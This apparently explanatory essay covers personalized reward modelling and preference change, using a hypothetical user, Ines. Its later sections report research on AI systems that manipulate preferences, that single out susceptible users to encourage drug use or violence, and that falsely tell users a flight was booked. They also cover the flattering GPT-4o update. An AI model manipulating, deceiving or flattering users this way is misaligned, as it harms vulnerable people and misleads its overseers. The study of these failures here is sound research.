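Suppose the gentle reply scores 3 for warmth and 1 for brevity, and the blunt one scores 1 and 3. If the population's weights are 0.6 for warmth and 0.4 for brevity, the rewards are 2.2 and 1.8, and the formula predicts that 60 percent of people will pick the gentle reply. If Ines's personal part is −0.4 for warmth and +0.4 for brevity, her rewards are 1.4 and 2.6, and the formula predicts that she will pick the blunt reply 77 percent of the time. Setting her personal part to zero gives her the same prediction as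 an average user. Researchers can do this for every user and measure how much worse the predictions get.

### Removing the personal part made almost no difference

Eldagla and colleagues tested this on Community Alignment, a dataset in which 15,000 people in five countries chose between AI replies. They used 200 people who had conversations in English, with a median of 225 comparisons each, and kept a fifth of the conversation turns for testing. The existing reward model correctly predicted 64 percent of the test comparisons, and their method predicted 67 percent. Removing the part of the method specific to each person changed accuracy by only about 0.07 percentage points, so the improvement came from learning what these users had in common.

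The result was the same for the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons and for the 37 with at least 250. Removing the penalty on personal parts, which might have suppressed real differences, didn't change it either. The test set had 9,010 comparisons, enough to detect a gain of two percentage points.

They also fitted the shared part to 140 users and tried to adapt it to 60 new ones, using a small number of comparisons from each:

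| Comparisons from each new user | Accuracy, shared part only | Accuracy with a personal part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

With five comparisons, the personal part lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. The loss varied so much between the three runs that it could be due to chance, but accuracy didn't rise in any of the four rows. Partial pooling shouldn't lower accuracy on average, so if the loss is real, the method probably gave those five comparisons too much weight.

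The shared part was much easier to learn. It beat the existing reward model by about three points even on people whose comparisons it had never seen. Eldagla and colleagues also divided 941 users into two halves and fitted each half separately. Predicting one half's comparisons with the preferences learned from the other half, instead of its own, changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that a population's preferences are easier to measure than an individual's, but preferences learned from one population may not predict another's. The shared part learned from PRISM predicted 60 percent of the comparisons in Community Alignment correctly, fewer than the existing reward model did.

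### A formatting error that looked like success

LoRe reported higher accuracy than Eldagla and colleagues could reproduce. The cause was a mistake in LoRe's released code, which stored the reply a user had chosen as ordinary text but the rejected reply as a list. The rejected reply therefore reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around it, and the model could tell which reply was rejected in every pair from the brackets alone. The test pairs had the same fault, so testing on unseen pairs didn't expose it.

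When Eldagla and colleagues repaired the code, accuracy fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, no better than the existing reward model. They say private correspondence with the LoRe team indicated that the error had affected the published figures. An accuracy of 98 percent would be suspicious for any model of this kind, because repeat tests suggest that people choose between AI replies too inconsistently for a model to predict their choices nearly that well.

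On Community Alignment, the repaired LoRe scored 61 percent, worse than the existing reward model. It fitted 99.5 percent of the comparisons it was trained on, so it had mostly memorised them. Lee and colleagues also ran LoRe on PRISM, where it predicted 60.0 percent of users' choices, about the same as a model without personalisation.

### Whether the method can find differences that exist

A method that finds no personal differences may just be bad at finding them. To test for this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users who each liked some of ten qualities and disliked others, and who all judged the same replies. A single shared direction predicted 52 percent of these users' choices, while a direction fitted to each user predicted 91 percent.

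They also used PRISM's real replies in a test where they divided the users into two groups and assigned them opposite preferences about one quality, such as how confident a reply sounds. They gave the method 15 comparisons per user, the median in PRISM's test data. Personal predictions were about 88 percent accurate, compared with 57 percent for shared ones.

So the method can find strong, simple differences even with little data. But the artificial users were much easier to learn about than Ines is. They never contradicted themselves, and Eldagla and colleagues left out pairs that a user was nearly indifferent about. Even so, when the researchers tried to match each user to the direction the method had learned for that user, they got about half wrong.

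A more basic limitation is that Eldagla and colleagues planted the differences in the embeddings, so their tests can't show whether the embeddings leave out whatever makes real people differ. They acknowledge that real preferences may be weaker than the planted ones or may appear in the data in another form. They also used only one base reward model, represented every reply in the same way, and tested only two datasets of real preferences.

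### A small gain on real users' choices

Lee and colleagues did find an improvement on PRISM. Their method also combines shared reward functions with personal weights, but it estimates both what each user prefers and how uncertain that estimate is. The estimate is more uncertain for someone who has made only three choices or whose choices are inconsistent, and training puts less weight on uncertain predictions. The method predicted 61.8 percent of users' choices, compared with 60.1 percent for a standard model with no personal part.

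That gain of 1.7 points is larger than the variation between runs, but it may not come from personalisation, because the two models also differ in how they are trained and how many reward functions they contain. Eldagla and colleagues gained three points over an existing reward model, and that gain came entirely from the shared part of their model. Removing the personal weights from Lee and colleagues' model, or giving it another user's choices, would show how much of their gain comes from personalisation.

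Their model's stated confidence also matched its accuracy more closely on PRISM. The average gap was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the standard model. This could be useful even if the gain in accuracy is small, because an assistant can ask Ines when its confidence in a guess about her is low.

The same method gained much more on PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated users. When the simulated users' preferences differed most, it predicted 95.3 percent of their choices, compared with 90.4 percent for the standard model. Personalisation helps more when researchers build clear differences into the simulated users.

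### Benchmarks in which the users made no choices

The most impressive results come from tests in which researchers constructed the correct answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions people asked about subjects such as the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with several criteria for a good answer, based on what that person said they needed. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote one answer that met the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. A reward model is correct if it scores the first answer higher.

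The best reward models were right about 70 to 75 percent of the time without any information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash was right 98 to 99 percent of the time when it could read the true criteria. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences that current models can't infer.

The top figure is less surprising given that Gemini judged the answers by the same criteria it had used to write them. The lower figure is well above chance partly because many of the criteria would suit almost anyone. For example, most people with a problem at work would want the answer to discuss how to talk to their supervisor. Human annotators also rated the rejected answers lower for general helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 or higher for the others. So the answers in each pair also differ in general helpfulness, although Ma and colleagues say they differ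 only in how well they suit one person.

The benchmark's most useful result for Ines's case is that models struggled to infer a person's criteria from their past questions. When Ma and colleagues gave general reward models a user's earlier questions, accuracy fell. When they trained a separate model to guess the criteria from those questions and gave the reward models its guesses instead, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. But it stayed far below the 98 percent that models reached when given the person's actual criteria.

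Writing style is easier to recognise. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to read one sample of a person's writing and judge which of two other texts matched it better. The training raised the model's accuracy from 72–78 percent to 92–95 percent. It did nearly as well on kinds of writing it hadn't trained on, such as blogs and chat logs.

The correct answers here weren't based on anyone's preferences either. A matching text was either another text by the same author or the sample itself with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The other text came from a different author or from a language model. The main test used only five authors, and the test on new kinds of writing used three. A reward model that recognises Ines's style would help an assistant draft emails in her name, but it wouldn't show how she wants the assistant to talk to her. She might write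 long, warm emails and still prefer short, blunt replies.

| Study | What decided the correct answer | Without personal information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | People's own preferences | 67% | 67% |
| Lee and colleagues, PRISM | People's own choices | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Lee and colleagues, PersonalLLM | Simulated users | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Ma and colleagues | Written criteria | 70–75% | 98–99% |
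| Li and colleagues | Authorship and generated text | not tested | 92–95% |

### Knowing more about someone doesn't guarantee a better reply

These studies all test whether a model can predict a preference. An assistant might also use what it knows about Ines to write a better reply. The main experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested this with 87 people, who compared replies written with and without their profile and notes. When the assistant was told to use this information where relevant, people preferred the reply that used it in 38.7 percent of comparisons, preferred the reply without it in 41.9 percent, and rated the two about the same in the rest.

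Whether people preferred replies that used memories depended on the assistant's instructions. When the researchers told the assistant to use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, people preferred the reply with memories slightly more often, by 43.3 to 40.6 percent. When the researchers told it to bring in personal details whenever possible, people preferred the reply without memories, by 49.3 to 34.6 percent.

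People's preferences also depended on which model wrote the replies. With ordinary instructions, people usually preferred the memory-based replies from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but they preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies without memories by 59.5 to 30.7 percent. The overall result therefore reflects how well these models used personal details as much as whether people want assistants to use them. The researchers also picked pairs of replies that differed more than they often would in ordinary use.

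These preferences came from the people concerned, and automatic judges didn't reproduce them well. In comparisons where people strongly preferred one reply, they chose the memory-based one 45 percent of the time, while a standard reward model with access to the memories chose it 81 percent of the time. A company relying on that reward model would conclude that its users wanted far more personal detail than they do.

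The study's own reward model did better, reaching 72.8 percent accuracy on people it hadn't trained on, compared with 55 percent for always choosing the reply without memories. The model uses facts about each person, such as how relevant their memories are to the question, but it gives those facts the same weight for everyone. A reply's length and number of headings had the most influence, but the model also learned, for example, that people dislike replies that make unjustified assumptions about them. An assistant can therefore take account of Ines's job or her bad week without knowing anything unusual about her preferences, as long as it has a good idea of how most people would want it to use that information.

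### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model given a lot of information about a real person and prompted to answer questions as that person would. If twins answer accurately, a company could ask Ines's twin how blunt to be instead of asking Ines.

Twin-2K-500, the best-known public dataset for building digital twins, contains more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Twins built from it predicted people's answers to questions that weren't used to build them with 71.7 percent accuracy. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), that is about 88 percent of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers.

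This sounds better than it is, because the measure gives partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. A model can therefore score well by giving everyone a typical answer.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a much broader test. They invited people from Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including whether they would share a news article or apply for a job, and asked their twins the same questions. They then compared the full twins with models that knew less:

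| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The correlations measure how well the models distinguished between people. The 500 answers improved the correlations, but the full twins were not significantly more accurate than models given only facts such as age, income and party. Peng and colleagues explain how both can be true. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while their full twins predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

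Occasion noise makes the twins look somewhat worse than they are. Even if a model predicted people's usual answers perfectly, its predictions couldn't correlate with their answers on a single occasion by more than the square root of those answers' reliability. If these outcomes were about as reliable as measures of attitudes to risk (0.25 to 0.61), a correlation of 0.197 with single answers would imply a correlation of about 0.25 to 0.4 with people's usual answers. The twins' predictions would then contain some information about individuals, but still not very much.

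The twins also answered too much alike. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, their answers varied less than the people's did. The twins' answers were closer to those of the demographics-only models than to those of the people they represented.

The twins weren't a good substitute for the population either. Their mean answer differed from the people's mean by 0.35 standard deviations, averaged across the outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking roughly ten real people would give a similar error.

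Their main tests used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, and the highest correlation from any setup was 0.232. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) later tried several newer models on the original Twin-2K-500 questions. Accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 percent, so the best only matched the original twins. Most correlations for individual questions were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

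In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published a stricter test of whether twins capture anything about individuals. They used 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500 that asked two groups the same question in different ways. The way the question was asked could shift both people's and twins' answers, producing a correlation even if the twins captured nothing about individuals. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted each group's average before comparing people with their twins. The median correlation was 0.028, and 10 of the 12 correlations were below 0.10.

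One experiment tested whether people choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for twins, so the twins reproduced it fairly well on average. But the correlation within groups was 0.003, so the twins did not indicate which people would answer unusually. In the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.26, the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction. Even there, adding twins to a survey would at best improve its precision as much as surveying 7 percent more people.

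These experiments were a hard test because, as Wang and colleagues point out, many of them have no obvious connection with the personal information the twins received. For example, knowing that Ines is sociable and votes for a particular party doesn't help much in predicting whether she will fall for a framing effect.

### Why personal differences are hard to learn

People may not differ much in which AI replies they like. They do have lasting disagreements about who should get a kidney and about American politics, but researchers chose those questions partly because they divide people. In ordinary conversations with an assistant, most people may prefer the clearer or more accurate reply.

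A personal model may not have much left to learn. The shared model correctly predicted 67 percent of comparisons in Community Alignment. If the noise ceiling there is similar to the one in the memory study, between 68 and 80 percent, a perfect model could do only 1 to 13 points better. Some of that gain would come from preferences people share but the shared model missed. This is a rough guess, because nobody judged the same replies in both datasets.

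Inconsistent answers also make a person's differences harder to detect, although inconsistency alone shouldn't hide them from a model that has hundreds of answers. Suppose most people pick the blunter reply 40 percent of the time and Ines picks it 60 percent of the time. Over 200 comparisons between a blunt reply and a gentle one, chance would typically shift her rate by about 3.5 points, so the 20-point difference would be obvious. But if the replies differed in bluntness in only 20 of the 200 comparisons, chance would typically shift her rate by about 11 points, and the difference would be easy to miss.

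This may be why even people with more than 200 comparisons gained nothing from a personal model. Perhaps very few of their answers were about any one thing on which they differed from other people. Similarly, the digital twins had 500 answers about each person, but few were relevant to the question at hand.

More relevant information about a person does help. Zhang and Ma used digital twins to predict people's answers to personality questions. Twins given only the most relevant earlier answers did nearly as well as twins given all of them, and much better than twins given only demographics. Peng and colleagues also found a large improvement for one outcome, how much people felt they lacked control. The correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full set of answers.

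The way a model represents replies could also hide personal differences. Eldagla and colleagues took their embeddings from a reward model trained to give each reply a single score. That training favors representing what makes a reply better for most people over qualities that some people like and others dislike. If the embeddings barely distinguish a blunt reply from a gentle one, no choice of weights can describe Ines's preference between them. This would explain why the method found planted differences but no real ones, though it would be explained equally well if the real differences were small.

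The most likely explanation seems to be a combination of small differences between people and too little relevant information. Researchers could settle much of the question by asking people in a dataset like Community Alignment to judge some of the same pairs again and measuring how much of their disagreement persists. If little of it does, better personal models won't help much. If most of it does, the models are missing something in people's answers, which researchers might capture by using a different representation or asking each user a few direct questions.

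## How individual and group preferences change, and who can change them

Suppose a company has learned how blunt Ines wants her assistant to be. This information could go out of date as she gets older or her circumstances change, or because the assistant itself changes what she wants. It could also become misleading if somebody, perhaps Ines herself, gives false answers. All of this can happen with a population too, but the speed and the resources required differ.

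### How far adults' views move over the years

A third interview helps show whether someone who changed their answer between the first two has changed their mind for good. If changes last, the third answer should resemble the second more than the first. If they don't, the first two answers should predict the third equally well.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, applied this test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. In the third interview, 147 of them repeated their new answer, compared with the 129 (about half) expected if all of them were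 just wavering.

Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. That is probably an undercount, because some of the 129 may have changed for good too. If *x* people changed permanently and half of the others repeated their new answer by chance, then

$$x + \frac{257 - x}{2} = 147$$

which makes *x* 37, or 1.6 percent of the sample. That is still very few people.

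Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), they analysed the same questions with a different method, treating each of the survey's three groups of participants separately. Settled views explained the answers better in 71 percent of cases, and lasting change in 16 percent.

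Answers to only three questions showed lasting change in every group: whether people read a newspaper, kept a gun at home, or went to bars. Outside circumstances help maintain such habits. A gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it, and someone who starts going to a bar may make friends there. Ines's wish for blunter replies has no such support, unless she changes a setting and forgets about it.

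Studies longer than four years have also found little change. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, analysed 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries. Some of the surveys followed people for more than a decade. On average, less than 10 percent of the lasting variation in answers came from changes during a survey, and the rest came from differences that already existed when it began. Temporary fluctuations accounted for more than four times as much variation as lasting change did.

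*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) found some lasting change on most questions, but the average was only about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. If the standard deviation in how blunt people want an AI to be were 3 points on a ten-point scale, that would be a change of about 0.2 points in a decade.

A few people could still have changed enormously even though the average change is this small. Edelmann and colleagues assume that people change steadily in one direction, so they count someone who changes and later changes back as fluctuating, not as having changed. The surveys mostly covered politics, family, religion and wellbeing, which may be more settled than tastes in software.

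Values seem to last too. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, asked 1,599 Dutch people about nine values, such as security and stimulation, seven times over 12 years. The average correlation between people's answers in one survey and the next, one to three years later, was 0.53. Over the full 12 years it was only slightly lower, at 0.44. If occasion noise explains why the short-term correlation is only 0.53, people's underlying values correlated at about 0.83 (0.44/0.53) over the 12 years.

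The youngest generation changed most, with a 12-year correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.47 for baby boomers. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues likewise found, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, that the values of people aged 20 to 28 at the start became more stable over eight years. But Smallenbroek and Stanciu, who also used Dutch data, found that values keep changing until late adulthood.

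What an assistant learned about a 45-year-old's values five years ago is probably still a fair guide, but the assistant should be more careful about relying on old information about a 19-year-old. For most adults, inconsistent answers from one day to the next seem to be a bigger problem than gradual change in their values.

### Public opinion can change when hardly anyone changes their mind

In 1972, over 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, that opinion was so rare that the General Social Survey stopped asking about it, as Kiley and Vaisey note. A population's views can change much more than those of most of its members, because older people die and younger people with different views replace them.

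Suppose 2 percent of a population is replaced each year, and 70 percent of the newcomers support a policy, compared with 30 percent of the people they replace. Support then rises by 0.8 percentage points a year, or 16 points in 20 years, without anyone changing their mind.

In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues attribute the change in views on gay rights both to many people adopting new views and to younger generations replacing older ones. Kiley and Vaisey also found some lasting change in individuals on all six of their questions about gay rights. They suggest that people were unusually open to revising their views because the issue was so prominent. Attitudes to legalising marijuana also changed a lot, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak evidence that individuals had changed, so most of that shift probably came from generational replacement.

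An assistant's users can be replaced much faster than a country's citizens. If its first users like blunt replies and later users prefer gentle ones, the best default could change within a year. Ines's assistant would need no adjustment, because her preferences would not have changed.

Most political opinion moves back and forth. Atkinson and colleagues find that on issues that divide the parties, the public usually turns against whatever the government is doing, which they compare to a thermostat. Americans become more conservative under a Democratic president and more liberal under a Republican, and after fifty years average opinion is roughly where it started.

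This could also happen if a company asks an assistant's users whether they want blunter or gentler replies than they get now. After the company makes the assistant blunter, more users will ask for gentler replies, even if no one's ideal level of bluntness has changed. The company could mistake this for a change in taste. Asking Ines the same question would cause the same confusion, so it is better to ask her which of several replies she prefers.

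### How a system can gain by changing what someone wants

An assistant can raise Ines's satisfaction by giving her what she wants or by changing her preferences to match what it gives her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how ordinary training can reward the second approach.

They imagine a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see any, and would rate the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the total after the system has shown Bob *n* conspiracy theories in a row is

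$$-100 + 100(n-1) = 100(n-2)$$

A system that plans only one step ahead will leave Bob alone. If it plans three or more steps ahead, it will always convert him, because his later enthusiasm outweighs his first reaction. It will do this even if nobody programs it to manipulate him, as long as it adds up his ratings as he gives them, much as recommendation systems add up clicks.

One possible remedy is to judge everything by what Bob wanted at the start. That protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them, the system will act to keep him believing them, even if he later begins to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

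Acting on someone's original wishes can also make them miserable. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition will encourage him to write poetry, even after he has come to dislike it.

Asking Bob for his opinion only at the end is even worse, because the system can change his preferences in one step and then get his approval. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF somewhat resembles this, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

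Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find serious flaws in all of them. The most cautious, which they propose themselves, allows the system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to inaction. In Bob's case, that means the system can do nothing. That rule would also prevent some useful influence, since people often go to a teacher or a therapist because they want to change. They point out that a different story with the same numbers could make the influence on Bob look desirable.

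Ines has conflicting preferences, as groups do, but an assistant can also change what she wants. This makes serving her harder than choosing between her present wishes. If receiving comfort makes her value it more, an assistant could comfort her every evening until she no longer wants to practise, and she would rate it very highly.

The example doesn't show that assistants can easily change people, and the survey evidence suggests that most influences on adults wear off. But *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012) found that, in an experiment on health care policy, participants who chose their own information stuck to the view they formed from the first framing they saw and rejected later framings. If Ines always asks her assistant before her friends, the assistant may have a similar advantage from being heard first.

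### Training on users' ratings can single out the susceptible

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when training rewards a model for pleasing its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards replies that the users rated highly and away from those rated poorly.

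At first, all the simulated users gave ratings that the model could exploit, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, the model encouraged people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence. When a booking tool failed, the model told users their flight was booked, because they couldn't see the error and gave better ratings for good news.

Most people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some users had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful encouragement. The others were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while treating everyone else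 properly. It also learned to target susceptible users from cues other than being described as gullible.

This model was trained on everyone's ratings, but the majority's good ratings didn't protect the minority, because the model could distinguish the two kinds of user and get high ratings from both. Williams and colleagues explain that paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. It can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. The danger to Ines therefore depends more on how much information the model has about her when it writes a reply than on whether a company trains on her ratings alone.

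The researchers expect separate models for each user to make the problem worse, though they didn't test this. The effect would presumably depend on the user. If Ines rewards honest advice, training a model only on her ratings doesn't encourage manipulation. If she doesn't, the training data contain no objections from other people to counteract her ratings.

Targeted manipulation was also hard to detect. With 2 percent of users susceptible, the model did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. If a company tested the model on 1,000 users, about 20 would be susceptible, and those 20 would give it good ratings.

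The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. They mixed in ordinary safety training, in one case as 75 percent of the data, which barely reduced the harmful behaviour but made the model look safer on the tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That stopped the booking assistant from lying about flights, but the assistant began subtly discouraging people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

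Asking the model to explain itself wouldn't have helped much either. When made to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This is a problem for Herd's hope that people can correct an AI by questioning it.

The experiments used simulated users, who may have been easier to read and exploit than real people. The models were also small by current standards, although the same behaviour appeared in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that training can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but not how many real users would reward it.

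### When one assistant talks to everyone

The flattering version of GPT‑4o shows that pooled ratings from real users can also reward bad behaviour. OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' ratings, better use of memory, and more recent data. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery before release, and its other tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good.

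However, OpenAI noticed the flattery quickly because it was so widespread. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, and the problem was clear by Sunday. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and it later restored the older version. A model that manipulated only one user in fifty might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that this could help or hurt. Looking further ahead gives a system a reason to avoid clickbait, their example of something that pleases users at first but gradually makes them distrust the system. But looking further ahead also made it worthwhile to convert Bob. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction will discourage flattery if flattery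 eventually annoys people, but may reward it if they come to depend on it.

An assistant that talks to everyone can push all users' answers in the same direction, whereas advice from many different friends would push them in different directions. Averaging the answers won't remove a shift they all share. Suppose the assistant makes each of 10,000 users want replies half a point gentler than before. Their average will also move by half a point, about 16 times the typical sampling error of 0.03 points in a survey of that size.

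People's wishes could also become more alike. Suppose users' lasting differences from the assistant's default are typically 3 points, and the assistant draws each user a fifth of the way towards that default. The differences would shrink to 2.4 points. Satisfaction would rise because the default suited people better, even though the company hadn't improved it. What happened to Bob would have happened to millions of people. By most of the measures a company uses, aligning the assistant to the population would have become easier.

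Such influence is easier to check for in a population than in one person. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing what happened to someone's preferences with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. A company can estimate this for a population by leaving some randomly chosen users on the old version and comparing the two groups later. It can't do this for Ines alone, because once she uses the new version, it can't observe how her preferences would have changed on the old one.

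But comparing averages can miss influence on a few people. If an update moves 2 percent of users by 5 points and doesn't affect anyone else, the average moves by only 0.1 points. With 1,000 users in each group, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.14 points. The company would have to look for unusually large changes in individuals, and occasion noise makes those hard to recognise.

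### When people misreport what they want

People can also mislead a system on purpose. Williams and colleagues mention users who might reward harmful replies to get more of them. Others may exaggerate to get their way.

One person's exaggeration hardly changes a large average. If Ines wants a bluntness of 7 but says 10, she moves the average of 10,000 users by 0.0003 points, compared with 0.3 in a panel of ten. But an organised group can noticeably shift even a large average. If 500 of the 10,000 users want a 7 and agree to say 10, they raise the average by 0.15, five times the typical sampling error.

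Choosing a different rule can reduce this problem but can't always remove it. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner from people's rankings. Suppose at least three options can win, people may rank them in any order, and the rule doesn't use chance. Then either one person's ranking always decides the winner, or someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

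Standard reward-model training applies the Borda count, which scores each reply by its place in users' rankings. For example, suppose four users rank three replies, with 2 points for first place and 1 for second. Two users rank them blunt, gentle, question, and the other two rank them gentle, blunt, question. The blunt and gentle replies tie with 6 points each, and the company keeps its current default, the blunt reply.

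One of the users who prefer gentleness could now pretend to like the blunt reply least. The blunt reply would then fall to 5 points, and the gentle reply would win. The users who prefer bluntness can do the same to the gentle reply. If all four users do this, every reply gets 4 points, including the question, which nobody wanted.

The theorem shows only that such situations exist. To exploit one, Ines would need to know roughly how other people were going to answer, and in a large population her answer would almost never change the result. For some simpler decisions, there are also rules under which no one gains by lying about their preference. If everyone is choosing a level of bluntness, and likes each level less the further it is from their favourite, the company can use the median answer. If the median is 5 and Ines's favourite is 7, she gains nothing by saying 10, because she is above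 the median either way. Fake accounts can still shift the median, since each one adds another answer.

If an assistant always gives Ines the reply she picks, she has no reason to misstate her preferences, because her ranking always decides. Partial pooling brings back the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the average user wants a 5, Ines wants a 7, and the assistant gives her answer a weight of 0.55. If she answers honestly, she will get about 6.1. To get a 7, she has to say about 8.6. Her incentive to exaggerate shrinks as she gives more answers and the assistant relies less on the average. The company could also let her choose the setting herself.

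### The cost of moving one person and of moving the average

How hard it is to shift a target depends on who is trying. The table shows what it would take to raise each measurement by at least half a point, assuming a company measures Ines's wishes by averaging five of her answers and the population's by averaging one answer from each of 10,000 users.

| Method | Ines | Average of 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|
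| False answers, each 5 points too high | 1 | 1,000 |
| Persuading people one at a time | Ines, by half a point | Everyone by half a point, or 1,000 people by 5 points |
| Changing an assistant that moves each of its users by half a point | 1 change | 1 change |

Ines is a much easier target than a population for outsiders who submit false answers or persuade people individually. Someone who borrowed her phone for a minute could submit false answers. A population's size offers little protection against a company whose assistant already talks to everyone in it, because one update reaches all the users. In two days, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT spoke to hundreds of millions of people, unintentionally making it flatter them.

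Outsiders may still prefer to manipulate the average, because the effort depends on how many people the company asks, and the result affects everyone it serves. If the company sets a default for 500 million users by asking 10,000 of them, 1,000 false answers will change the replies that all 500 million receive, whereas one false answer to Ines's assistant changes only the replies she receives. Few people would bother to do that unless they had a particular interest in her, such as a swindler or a jealous partner, and they might know exactly which answer to change.
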